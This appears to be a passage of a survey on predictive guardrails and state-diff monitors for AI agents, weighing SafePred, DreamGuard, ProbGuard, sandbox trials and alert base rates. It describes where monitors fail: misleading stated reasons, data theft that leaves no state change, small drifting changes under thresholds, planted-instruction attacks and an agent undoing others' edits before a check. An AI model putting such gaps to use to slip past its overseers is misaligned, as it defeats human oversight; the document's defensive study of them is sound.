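### The halting-problem argument

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, argue that predicting an agent's behaviour is as hard as the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it for every case. The argument has four steps:

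1. Suppose a verifier could correctly classify every possible agent as safe or unsafe before it runs.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Build an agent that simulates M on w and deletes the system's files if, and only if, M stops.
3. The verifier's answer for this agent would reveal whether M stops.
4. No program can always determine that, so the verifier cannot exist.

The proof rules out a verifier that always gives a correct answer, for every possible agent, with no limit on how long the agent runs. It doesn't rule out a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", and an operator could refuse to run those agents. It also doesn't rule out a guard that blocks the command when the agent tries to delete the files, because that doesn't require determining whether M stops.

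Predicting the effects of one action is a different problem from predicting what the agent will do next, because the agent has already chosen the action. For a resize, the predictor has to know what RDS will do. An action can also be a script that the agent wrote, and a script can be any program. But whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps is always decidable, since one can run it for that many steps. If the script may run for at most ten minutes, somebody can run it for that long on an exact copy of the system and see what it does. Shi and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other properties of what programs compute, but that theorem also puts no limit on how long a program may run.

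Even with a time limit, a trial run lacks information about outside services and other users, which can change the result. The script can also schedule a job for the next day. The state diff would include the new schedule entry but not the job's effects, so the predictor would have to examine the job as a separate action.

Shi and colleagues question whether checking each step separately is enough, since a harmless command to list files can prepare for a command that deletes them. A check on every action would still examine the deletion, but it is more likely to miss a plan in which every step is allowed. They give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it could use either to summarise meeting notes or to find password reset links. Both uses could leave the mailbox in the same state, so even a perfect prediction of the changes would not distinguish them.

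## Do agents behave more safely when predictions screen their actions?

A *predictive guardrail* predicts the effects of an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if they look dangerous. This amounts to comparing the expected effects with the permitted ones before the agent acts. Developers of such guardrails report large gains in safety. But a study from November 2026 shows that these gains are weak evidence of accurate predictions, because a guardrail can also raise safety scores by preventing the agent from doing much.

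### SafePred

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a guardrail for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. In one of their examples, an agent needs a different version of Python for a project and changes the copy that the operating system uses. The project then runs, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A guardrail that judges only how an action looks at the moment would probably allow the change. SafePred works as follows:

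1. A language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the user's task.
2. When the agent proposes an action, a world model receives the proposal, a text version of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and the policies.
3. The world model writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term forecast of whether the action helps the task, obstructs later steps or does something irreversible. It does not simulate the steps in between, because such simulations become unreliable.
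4. The world model lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

In the storage task, a good short-term forecast of the firewall command's effects would include that outside machines will be able to connect. The general policy might be enough to stop the command, since a resize does not need the new firewall rule.

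Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, using an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks in which the agent may follow planted instructions or make harmful mistakes of its own. WASP covers websites with planted malicious instructions. One of the systems they compared, HarmonyGuard, checks actions against policies without predicting their effects.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
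|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred used almost twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the agent alone and took about three times as long. Unusually for a safety measure, it raised task completion, probably because its explanations helped the agent choose better actions.

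The evidence for the long-term forecasts is weaker than these scores suggest. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. Without a guardrail, the agent followed the policies in 41 of them (93.2%). With SafePred, it followed them in all 44, but the rate fell back to about 93% when SafePred ran without its long-term forecasts, so the forecasts' benefit amounts to three tasks. The agent also followed the policies in all 44 tasks when its prompt included a general safety instruction, but it then completed only one task.

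SafePred also assumes that the agent is not malicious. It addresses dangers from attackers who plant instructions and from the agent's own poor reasoning. The assumption matters because the world model reads the agent's stated reasons for an action before judging it, and a dishonest agent could write misleading reasons.

### Later designs

*SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar check to agents that operate phone apps. It first screens the user's instruction, so it can reject a malicious request before the agent acts. It then predicts, in words, the consequences of each proposed action.

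Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained one model both to forecast how a run will continue and to judge whether it is safe. The reward for a forecast has two parts:

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

Similarity measures how well the forecast matches the actual continuation, and usefulness measures how often the forecast leads to the correct verdict. With λ = 0.5, the resulting guardrail reduced the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes from 40% to 7% across four benchmarks.

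Xiong and colleagues also tested how much the forecasts contributed. On three of the benchmarks, the average rate was 12.3% when the model judged without a forecast, 7.2% when it used its own forecast, and 5.2% when it received a summary of what actually happened next. This is good evidence that a forecast's content can matter. However, a forecast trained partly for usefulness may omit harmless changes, and each omission would count as a mismatch when the forecast is later compared with what changed.

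*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network that predicts numbers instead of text. The network summarises the run so far as a fixed-length list of numbers and predicts how the proposed action would change that list. It uses the prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for risk that builds up over several steps. The guardrail allows, holds or blocks the action depending on these scores. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

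DreamGuard detected 96% of unsafe runs on the benchmark that supplied its training data and falsely flagged 4% of safe runs. On three other benchmarks, it detected between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs, with false alarm rates between 10% and 29%. Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on all four benchmarks, and it detected only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs. SafePred's scores of 97.6% and 99.0% evidently do not hold in every setting, although Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor to DreamGuard, and detecting unsafe runs is a different task from guiding an agent to follow policies.

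The design that makes DreamGuard fast also makes its forecasts hard to check later. Each forecast is a list of numbers, and nobody can read a firewall setting from it, so a program cannot compare it with a state diff.

### Forecasts from transition statistics

A guardrail can also estimate danger by counting what happened in earlier runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. *ProbGuard* then counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off ended with the stove on, a probability of 17%.

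These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

The threshold and response make a large difference. Without monitoring, a simulated household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped every run whose probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but task completion fell to 10.4%. When it warned the agent instead, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.1% of cases and completed 47.7% of tasks.

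Tests in a driving simulator showed a similar trade-off. A threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the car broke a traffic law. Raising the threshold to 0.7 gave 15 seconds' warning in that scenario but also caused an alarm in every safe scenario.

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) apply the same idea to office and technical tasks, where steps that look acceptable alone can add up to a data leak. Their system tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules convert these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

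From the mild level, the recorded runs stayed there 74% of the time, moved to elevated 13% of the time and went straight to violated 13% of the time. From elevated, 7% of steps led to violated. The probability that a run at the mild level reaches a violation within two steps is therefore:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

Within five steps, it is 46%. The monitor uses separate statistics for four types of task. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). With so few safe runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be between 5% and 27%. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

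Most of the monitor's success may come from knowing the type of task. Across the 357 recorded runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 system administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at the agent's actions, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and falsely flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). DreamGuard was trained on the same benchmark and also reads the task instruction, so it could have learned the same shortcut.

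The labels add to the problem because Dhodapkar and Pishori classify actions mainly by which tool the agent used. A run can count as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive details before sending an email.

These statistics also give little information about the action itself. The storage task would probably count as system administration, where the estimated probability of a violation within five steps is below 5% at every risk level. The monitor would therefore be unlikely to stop the agent from opening the firewall.

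### Do the predictions cause the improvement?

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents in three modes. In the first, agents worked without external predictions. In the second, predictions were optional, so an agent could ask a world model about an action and ignore the answer. In the third, predictions were mandatory. The world model checked proposed actions, and a gate returned the risky ones for revision. In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

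The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which restricts the tools, files and information an agent may use. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, and its completion score gives partial credit. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, where "safe success" means the agent completed the task and the benchmark confirmed that it did so safely. Each cell below gives results without predictions, with optional predictions and with mandatory predictions, in that order.

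| Agent | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: safe success | Household: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
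| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

Mandatory predictions improved the safety scores of all four agents on digital tasks by 3 to 10 points. On household tasks, they increased safe success for Gemini but reduced it for the other three. Optional predictions had no consistent benefit in either environment.

Making predictions mandatory increased average token use on digital tasks by a factor of 6.3, from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per task. On household tasks, token use roughly tripled.

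When predictions were optional, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs. After a consultation on a digital task, they usually changed their action, but the recorded rate of changes from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation. In one run, the agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model about it. The model predicted no violations, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

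The trade-off between safety and completion remained when the agent and the world model came from different developers. With Qwen as the agent and Gemini or DeepSeek as the world model, mandatory predictions raised the safety score by 3 to 4 points and lowered completion by 1 to 3 points.

#### Missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven world models on recorded runs, where the outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct, and *recall*, the share of risky actions that the model identified. The two measures can differ greatly. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

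The models had to judge the current action and later ones, up to the sixth on digital tasks and the third on household tasks. Several models missed many more risks in actions after the first, even when their accuracy stayed fairly stable, but Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well.

Part of this difficulty comes from having to predict what the agent will do next, which a comparison after every action does not require.

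#### Irrelevant, reversed and verified feedback

The most revealing tests kept the gate but changed the feedback. These are the results for Qwen on digital tasks:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

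In the irrelevant condition, the agent might read that its workspace contained several folders and documents, which would not help it revise a risky action. Qwen's safety still rose above its normal level, while completion fell by more than 10 points. Qwen therefore did not need a meaningful explanation to score well on safety. But the test kept the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it does not show that the gate could work without any information about risk. Irrelevant text had a similar effect on GLM, but it reduced both safety and completion for Gemini.

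A more drastic test reversed the predictions, so the gate blocked actions that the world model had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. Safety reached 90.1, but the agent completed very little. Gemini's results were even more extreme, with a safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. If most proposed actions are harmless, such a gate blocks most of the work, and an agent that does little has few opportunities to break a rule. A gated agent's safety score therefore means little without its completion score.

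In the sandbox condition, the system did a trial run of each proposed action instead of predicting its result, then checked the result against the safety rules. Qwen's safety score, 84.7, was almost the same as with ordinary predictions, and GLM's also barely changed. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4 with no drop in task completion. Better information can therefore help, but all three models still violated safety rules. A trial of one action covers only that action and the rules the system can test, so it can miss harm that depends on what the agent does later.

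Screening can fail even after the agent gets sensible advice. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model's output included advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it again proposed pouring. This time the world model's output described the hazard as "manageable" and gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action. The run failed its safety check.

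### Comparing predictions with results after a gate

A gate's safety score can rise even when its predictions are wrong, because blocking a harmless action rarely breaks a rule. Suppose a predictor wrongly forecasts that resizing the database will open the firewall. The gate blocks the resize, the firewall stays closed and the safety score is perfect. If the resize had run, comparing the forecast with the state diff would have put the firewall change on the missing list, revealing the error.

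Comparing predicted changes with actual ones exposes every wrong prediction about a recorded part of the state, but only for actions that run. A blocked action leaves no result to compare, so a predictor that is too cautious can keep making the same mistake unnoticed. Running a sample of blocked actions on a copy of the system that cannot reach real services would reveal some of these errors.

The forecast must also name specific changes, because a word like "manageable" gives a program no particular change to look for in a diff. SafePred's short-term forecasts list screen elements that should appear or disappear, which a program could compare with the next screen. If the agent revises an action after the gate blocks it, the operator needs to save the forecast for the revised action, since that is the one that will run.

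## How is the observed change compared with the expected one?

Subtracting one list of effects from the other is easy, but the result depends on choices made beforehand: what to record, which differences to ignore, how closely values must match, how long to wait for slow effects, and which state to compare with. Poor choices produce mismatches even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Because misbehaviour is rare, even a low rate of these mismatches can cause far more alerts than misbehaviour does.

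### What to record

| Record | What it contains in the storage task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's reply | "status: modifying" | most side effects, and whether the change really happened |
| Audit log | each logged change, with its time and account | changes that the system does not log |
| Snapshots | every recorded setting that ended up different | changes that somebody reversed in between, and anything the agent only read |
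| System calls | programs started, files opened, servers contacted | what a remote service did with a request |

Tool replies are the easiest record to collect and the least reliable. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* lists four ways in which a reply or an immediate check can mislead an agent:

- The connection times out after the service has received the request. The agent sees an error although the change may have gone through.
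- The change has happened, but the service still returns the old value for a while.
- Only part of an action succeeded, and the reply may report success anyway.
- Somebody else has changed the record since the agent last read it, so an action that looked valid fails.

*Callability Is Not Operability* tested agents on tasks with misleading replies. Checking the actual state reduced wrong final claims by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The reduction was 48 points for a DeepSeek model but zero for a GPT model.

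*AgentSpy* records a much lower-level source, *system calls*, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Logging starts after the set-up and stops before the results are copied out, so that neither is mistaken for the agent's behaviour. In one example, a planted instruction tells the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The agent's own log contains one command that finished without an error, but the system calls show that the script opened a private key and connected to an unknown server.

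The researchers then applied fixed rules to these logs, such as a ban on opening private keys. They tested five tasks in 50 runs, 25 with a planted attack and 25 without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs. The rules caught 14 of these and raised no alert in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same attack, which added an outside server to Git's settings. This changed a file inside the agent's own workspace, where the rules allow changes. Comparing snapshots with a list of expected file changes would have revealed the new setting, so logs and snapshots complement each other.

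Monitoring caused no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons, but each comparison had only ten runs per condition, so only a large slowdown would have been detectable.

System call logs are less useful when the effects happen on somebody else's machines. In the storage task, if the agent used a script, the log would show the script starting and a connection to AWS, but not whether AWS had enlarged the disk, opened the firewall or done both. To find that out, the operator has to read the settings from AWS or use AWS's audit log.

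### Removing harmless variation

Two records of the same behaviour will differ in timestamps, generated identifiers and process numbers. *AgentSpy* discards process numbers and keeps the names of commands, files and servers, which stay the same from run to run.

It also converts counts into proportions. An agent that contacts one server 10 times and another twice gets the same result as one that contacts them 20 and 4 times. This removes variation from repeated attempts, but it would also hide the fact that an agent did everything twice. Proportions are therefore unsuitable for effects such as payments or emails, where the number matters.

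Treating differently formatted values, such as "0" and "False", as equal avoids some false alarms but can hide errors. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes an error that exists only in the type of a stored field, while everything the user sees looks correct. This would happen, for example, if a database held the text "200" where other programs expect the number 200. A comparison that treats the two as equal would miss the error. It is safer to convert the predicted value to the field's proper type and leave the observed value as the system stored it.

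### Matching the effects and waiting for them

Each assertion that Pysklo and colleagues use has four parts: the kind of change, the table, conditions on the fields, and the number of matching changes. In that form, the expectation for the storage task would be:

- kind of change: updated
- table: databases
- conditions: name = "orders", storage = 200
- count: 1

The firewall change matches no assertion, so the run fails. The count matters because an agent that gets no reply may repeat an action. One test task in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* requires exactly one welcome message to a customer. If the agent sends a second message after a timeout, both messages satisfy the other three parts, and the error shows up only in the count.

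A prediction can leave some values open, as a Terraform plan does. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes E-Ledger, a system in which an agent predicts how each action will change the state before taking it. Each prediction names a table, field, operation and new value, and marks the change as direct or as a side effect. An agent about to create a user account can predict the name and email address, but it writes a placeholder for the account's identifier, which the server will choose.

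E-Ledger also treats a field missing from a reply as unknown rather than unchanged. In one of its test cases, an agent registered a server at a cost of $10,500, and the reply reported success without mentioning the cost. About one second later, a hidden rule raised the stored cost to $12,575. A comparison based on the reply could not have checked the cost, and a snapshot taken within that second would probably have matched the prediction.

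A check that runs too early can wrongly pass an action or raise a false alarm. *AgentSpy* distinguishes prohibitions from obligations, which helps to decide when to report a result. A single event is enough to break a prohibition, so a check can report an open firewall rule at once. An obligation can be met until its deadline, so a check should report a missing resize only after the period in which AWS might carry it out has ended.

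### What to compare the new state with

The longer a check waits, the more changes other people and programs make in the meantime. Whether those changes count against the agent depends on the *baseline*, the state with which the check compares the new one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this choice for agents that learn from rewards. To discourage side effects, they subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

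total reward = r − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The experiments compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

**The starting state.** In one world, an agent walks through a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent is penalised when the customer eats the sushi, because the world then differs from its starting state. With two of the three distance measures, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, it usually left the sushi alone.

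One baseline is **the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start**. It solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it fails when the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a difference. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

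The baseline can be **the state if the agent had skipped only its latest action**, which Krakovna and colleagues call *stepwise inaction* and credit to Turner and colleagues. It avoided both problems, but comparing only the current states misses effects that appear later. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. So the method predicts how both states would develop if the agent did nothing further, and compares the two futures.

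A check on expected effects can also use the predicted state as a baseline. Suppose the database has a 100 GB disk, a closed firewall and a rule to keep backups for 7 days. The agent enlarges the disk to 200 GB and opens the firewall. At the same time, a colleague extends the backup period to 14 days.

| Baseline | Its contents | Differences from the new state |
|---|---|---|
| State before the action | 100 GB, closed, 7 days | storage, firewall, backups |
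| State if the agent had done nothing | 100 GB, closed, 14 days | storage, firewall |
| Predicted state, ignoring other people | 200 GB, closed, 7 days | firewall, backups |
| Predicted state, including other people's changes | 200 GB, closed, 14 days | firewall |

If the check compares against the state before the action and excludes the expected storage change, the firewall and backup changes remain, so it counts the colleague's edit as the agent's. Only the last baseline leaves just the firewall change. It requires a prediction of what the action will do and knowledge of what would have happened without it.

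The sushi result also suggests a risk in blaming the agent for every mismatch. If an operator penalised it for each one, the agent would have a reason to reverse the colleague's edit before the check ran.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. Krakovna and colleagues worked it out using a perfect model of their grid worlds, but no one has such a model of a live cloud account. An operator can approximate what would have happened by running the agent where nobody else makes changes, or by checking so soon after each action that few other changes occur. The operator can also use the audit log to exclude changes made from other accounts from the comparison.

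That last method works only if the agent uses its own account and nobody else uses it. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found elsewhere, so filtering by account might have excluded the deletion from the observed changes. Automatic changes can cause the same error. In E-Ledger's test case, the system recorded "admin" as the account that raised the server's cost. If the agent had used a different account, the filter would have treated the increase as unrelated to the agent's action, even though creating the record had triggered it.

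"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but defining such a baseline for every task is hard.

### Scoring what is left

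Once the check has a list of mismatches, it can report each one or combine them into a score. *AgentSpy* scores the similarity of two runs, a and b:

similarity = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

Each r is a command, file or server, and pₐ(r) is its share of the activity of that type in run a. The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the runs have nothing in common. The system averages the scores for commands, files and servers.

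In tests on 77 tasks, three runs of the same task by GPT-5.6 Terra had an average similarity of 0.60. When one or two of the runs came from a very different task, the average was 0.30. Across three models, sets of runs from one task scored higher than mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons. This is good enough to tell tasks apart, but an average of 0.60 means that runs of the same task normally vary a lot. For instance, one agent successfully checked a list of citations three times, but in the third run it also tried ordinary web searches, and its commands had a similarity of only 0.36 to those of either earlier run. With this much normal variation, the similarity score would not be enough to detect one extra command that opened a firewall.

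State diffs should vary less than the commands that produce them, because different commands can lead to the same final state. But a similarity score can still be high when an unexpected change is serious. If 100 expected changes occur and the firewall also opens, the lists of expected and observed changes share 100 of 101 entries, a similarity of 99%.

A score could instead reflect how serious each change is. One obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found this too crude, because an agent that has broken one vase gets the maximum penalty and loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of options:

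d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states s. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the disk can have 100 or 200 GB and the firewall can be open or closed, which makes four states, all reachable at the start. The resize can't be reversed, so it makes the two 100 GB states unreachable, and d = 2/4 = 0.5. Opening the firewall alone leaves all four states reachable, so d = 0, and the requested change, the resize, gets the higher penalty.

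Using the predicted state as the baseline removes the penalty for the resize, but the firewall change still scores zero because the four states do not include the irreversible harm, which is an outsider copying the customer data. The exact measure is also impractical for anything larger than a grid world because it requires comparing all pairs of states. For now, it is more realistic to rank mismatches using a list of settings that always need human review, such as firewall rules and access rights.

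### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

E-Ledger uses mismatches to improve an agent's knowledge of business software. Gao and colleagues tested it on World of Workflows, the benchmark with hidden business rules. While the agent works, one model records what the tools reveal about the current state, and a program checks each proposed action against company policy. Afterwards, a method called WorldAbduct examines the run. For each action that changed something, a language model compares the prediction with the tool's reply and with what the system recorded. It then looks for one of five causes:

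1. The agent's prediction was wrong.
2. The tracking model recorded the reply incorrectly.
3. The reply contained too little information, so the agent should have read the state again.
4. A hidden rule caused an additional change.
5. The program that checks company policy contains a mistake.

A suspected hidden rule goes to another agent, which tests it on fresh records. In the case of the $10,500 server, the agent had registered six pieces of equipment, and the benchmark reported a wrong cost for only one. WorldAbduct first guessed that the rule applied only above $10,000. But the benchmark had stopped at the first error, and the other five costs had never been checked. New trials at $9,000 and $10,000 produced stored costs of $10,850 and $12,000, which led to the correct rule:

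stored cost = 1.15 × submitted cost + 500

The agent also found that the rule applies only when somebody creates a record, so correcting the cost afterwards works. A comparison should report every mismatch, because stopping at the first one makes the remaining fields look correct.

Across four models, the agents launched 64 such investigations. They confirmed 50 suspected rules directly and 8 after revising them, and left 6 unresolved. After duplicates were merged, 54 rules remained. Gao and colleagues compared these with the benchmark's real rules and judged 49 fully correct and 5 partly correct. The average investigation took 13 to 19 actions, depending on the model.

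The main result is the share of tasks that the agent completed, or correctly refused, without breaking a policy:

| Model | Plain agent | E-Ledger with the best alternative method | E-Ledger with WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 65% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 75% | 80% |

WorldAbduct's advantage of 5 to 15 percentage points looks less certain because the test had only 20 tasks and each system ran once. The advantage is therefore one to three tasks per model. The gain over the plain agent is much larger.

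In a separate test on GLM-5.3-Flash, using only the comparison of predictions, replies and recorded state raised safe completion from 30% to 55%. The share of runs that followed policy stayed at 85%, so the improvement came from finishing more tasks.

The five causes do not include misbehaviour. This is reasonable for a system that helps an agent do its job, but a supervisory system using these causes would always attribute an unauthorised firewall change to somebody's mistake or turn it into a new rule about firewalls.

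The experiments could still help with supervision. If someone defending an agent suggests that resizing a database opens the firewall, an operator can resize a fresh test database and do nothing else. If the firewall stays closed, the explanation is probably wrong, provided the test database has the same settings as the real one. WorldAbduct would need a small change to allow it to reject a rule, because in the business software tests it could only accept a rule, revise it or leave it unresolved.

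### What an alert proves

Even a check that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are misbehaviour. The check detects 90% of the misbehaviour and has a false alarm rate of 2%. It then raises 9 true alerts (10 × 0.9) and about 200 false ones (9,990 × 0.02). Only 9 of 209 alerts, about 4%, are real. In general:

share of alerts that are real = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

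Here p is the share of actions that are misbehaviour, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise the share only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference:

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.09% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

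Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that looks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, with two break-ins that affect ten records each. Even if the software flagged all twenty of those records, a false alarm rate of 0.001% would make one third of its alerts false. He also cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships that suggests most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. A false alarm rate of 0.09% may therefore be too high.

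Recent detectors for AI agents also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that ranks a hijacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alerts were real when attacks made up 2% of runs. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, 0.4% of alerts would be real, or about 250 false alerts for each real one. The share of real alerts also depended on which harmless runs were used. With attacks at 2% of runs, it was 11.7% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult cases.

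A test with too many failures can make a detector look far better than it is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of alerts were correct in a test where 87% of the runs were failures, and warns that most alerts would be false at realistic failure rates. It recommends setting the alert threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle.

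Many of the false alerts from a comparison of effects will share a cause, so one correction can remove many of them. If 180 of the 200 false alerts come from the same unlisted side effect, adding that effect to the predictor reduces the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, and 31% of the remaining alerts are real. WorldAbduct's method of testing suspected rules could be useful for this.

A second check can also help. With the rates in the example, an alert multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 45 (0.90 / 0.02). If another check had the same rates and its errors were independent, about two thirds of the actions that both checks flagged would be misbehaviour, but requiring both to flag an action would catch only 81% of misbehaviour. If both checks used the same faulty prediction, they would make the same errors, and the second would add almost nothing.

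Showing that a check's false alarm rate is low enough takes a large test. To show with 95% confidence that a check flags fewer than 0.09% of harmless actions, a tester would have to run it on about 3,300 of them without a false alarm.

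## Does the comparison catch subtle deviations or only crude ones?

A program that compares every recorded field with an exact expected value finds one changed field among a million as reliably as it finds a thousand. The open firewall rule in the storage example is a single value, and it still appears on the list of unexpected effects. But if an agent sends the whole customer table to an outside server, the rows may not change, and then the state diff is empty. Whether the comparison catches a deviation therefore depends less on the deviation's size than on whether it changes anything on record and whether the check would accept that change as expected.

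### Kinds of deviation

| Deviation | Example around the storage task | Does a state diff reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass deletion | the agent deletes all old backups | yes, with one entry per backup |
| Extra record | it creates a database user nobody asked for | yes, if unlisted changes count as mismatches |
| Duplicate of a requested record | it makes two backups before the resize when the person wanted one | only if the check counts records |
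| Wrong value in an expected field | it sets the disk to 500 GB | only if the check compares values as well as places |
| Omission | it reports success but leaves the disk at 100 GB | yes, if the expectation requires the change |
| Reading and disclosing data | it uploads the customer table to an outside server | usually not |
| Permitted change for a bad purpose | it enlarges the disk as asked, but plans to hide stolen files there | the change appears, but matches the expectation |
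| Many small changes | it lets costs creep up by a little each day | each change may appear, but stay below the alarm threshold |

A diff lists every item in a mass deletion, but a score computed from the diff can still make a large deviation look minor. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured the damage that agents did to business databases. It rated the severity of each changed record by the tool that changed it, and gave the run the highest of these ratings. One run in which an agent wrongly reassigned 189 customer cases was still rated "low", because the tool for reassigning a case had a low rating and the number of cases did not affect the rating.

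If the agent emails the customer table from an office account, the disclosure appears in the diff because the sent message is a new record. If a script uploads the table directly, the evidence is in the script's system calls instead. The rules tested on such calls with *AgentSpy* caught every successful data theft.

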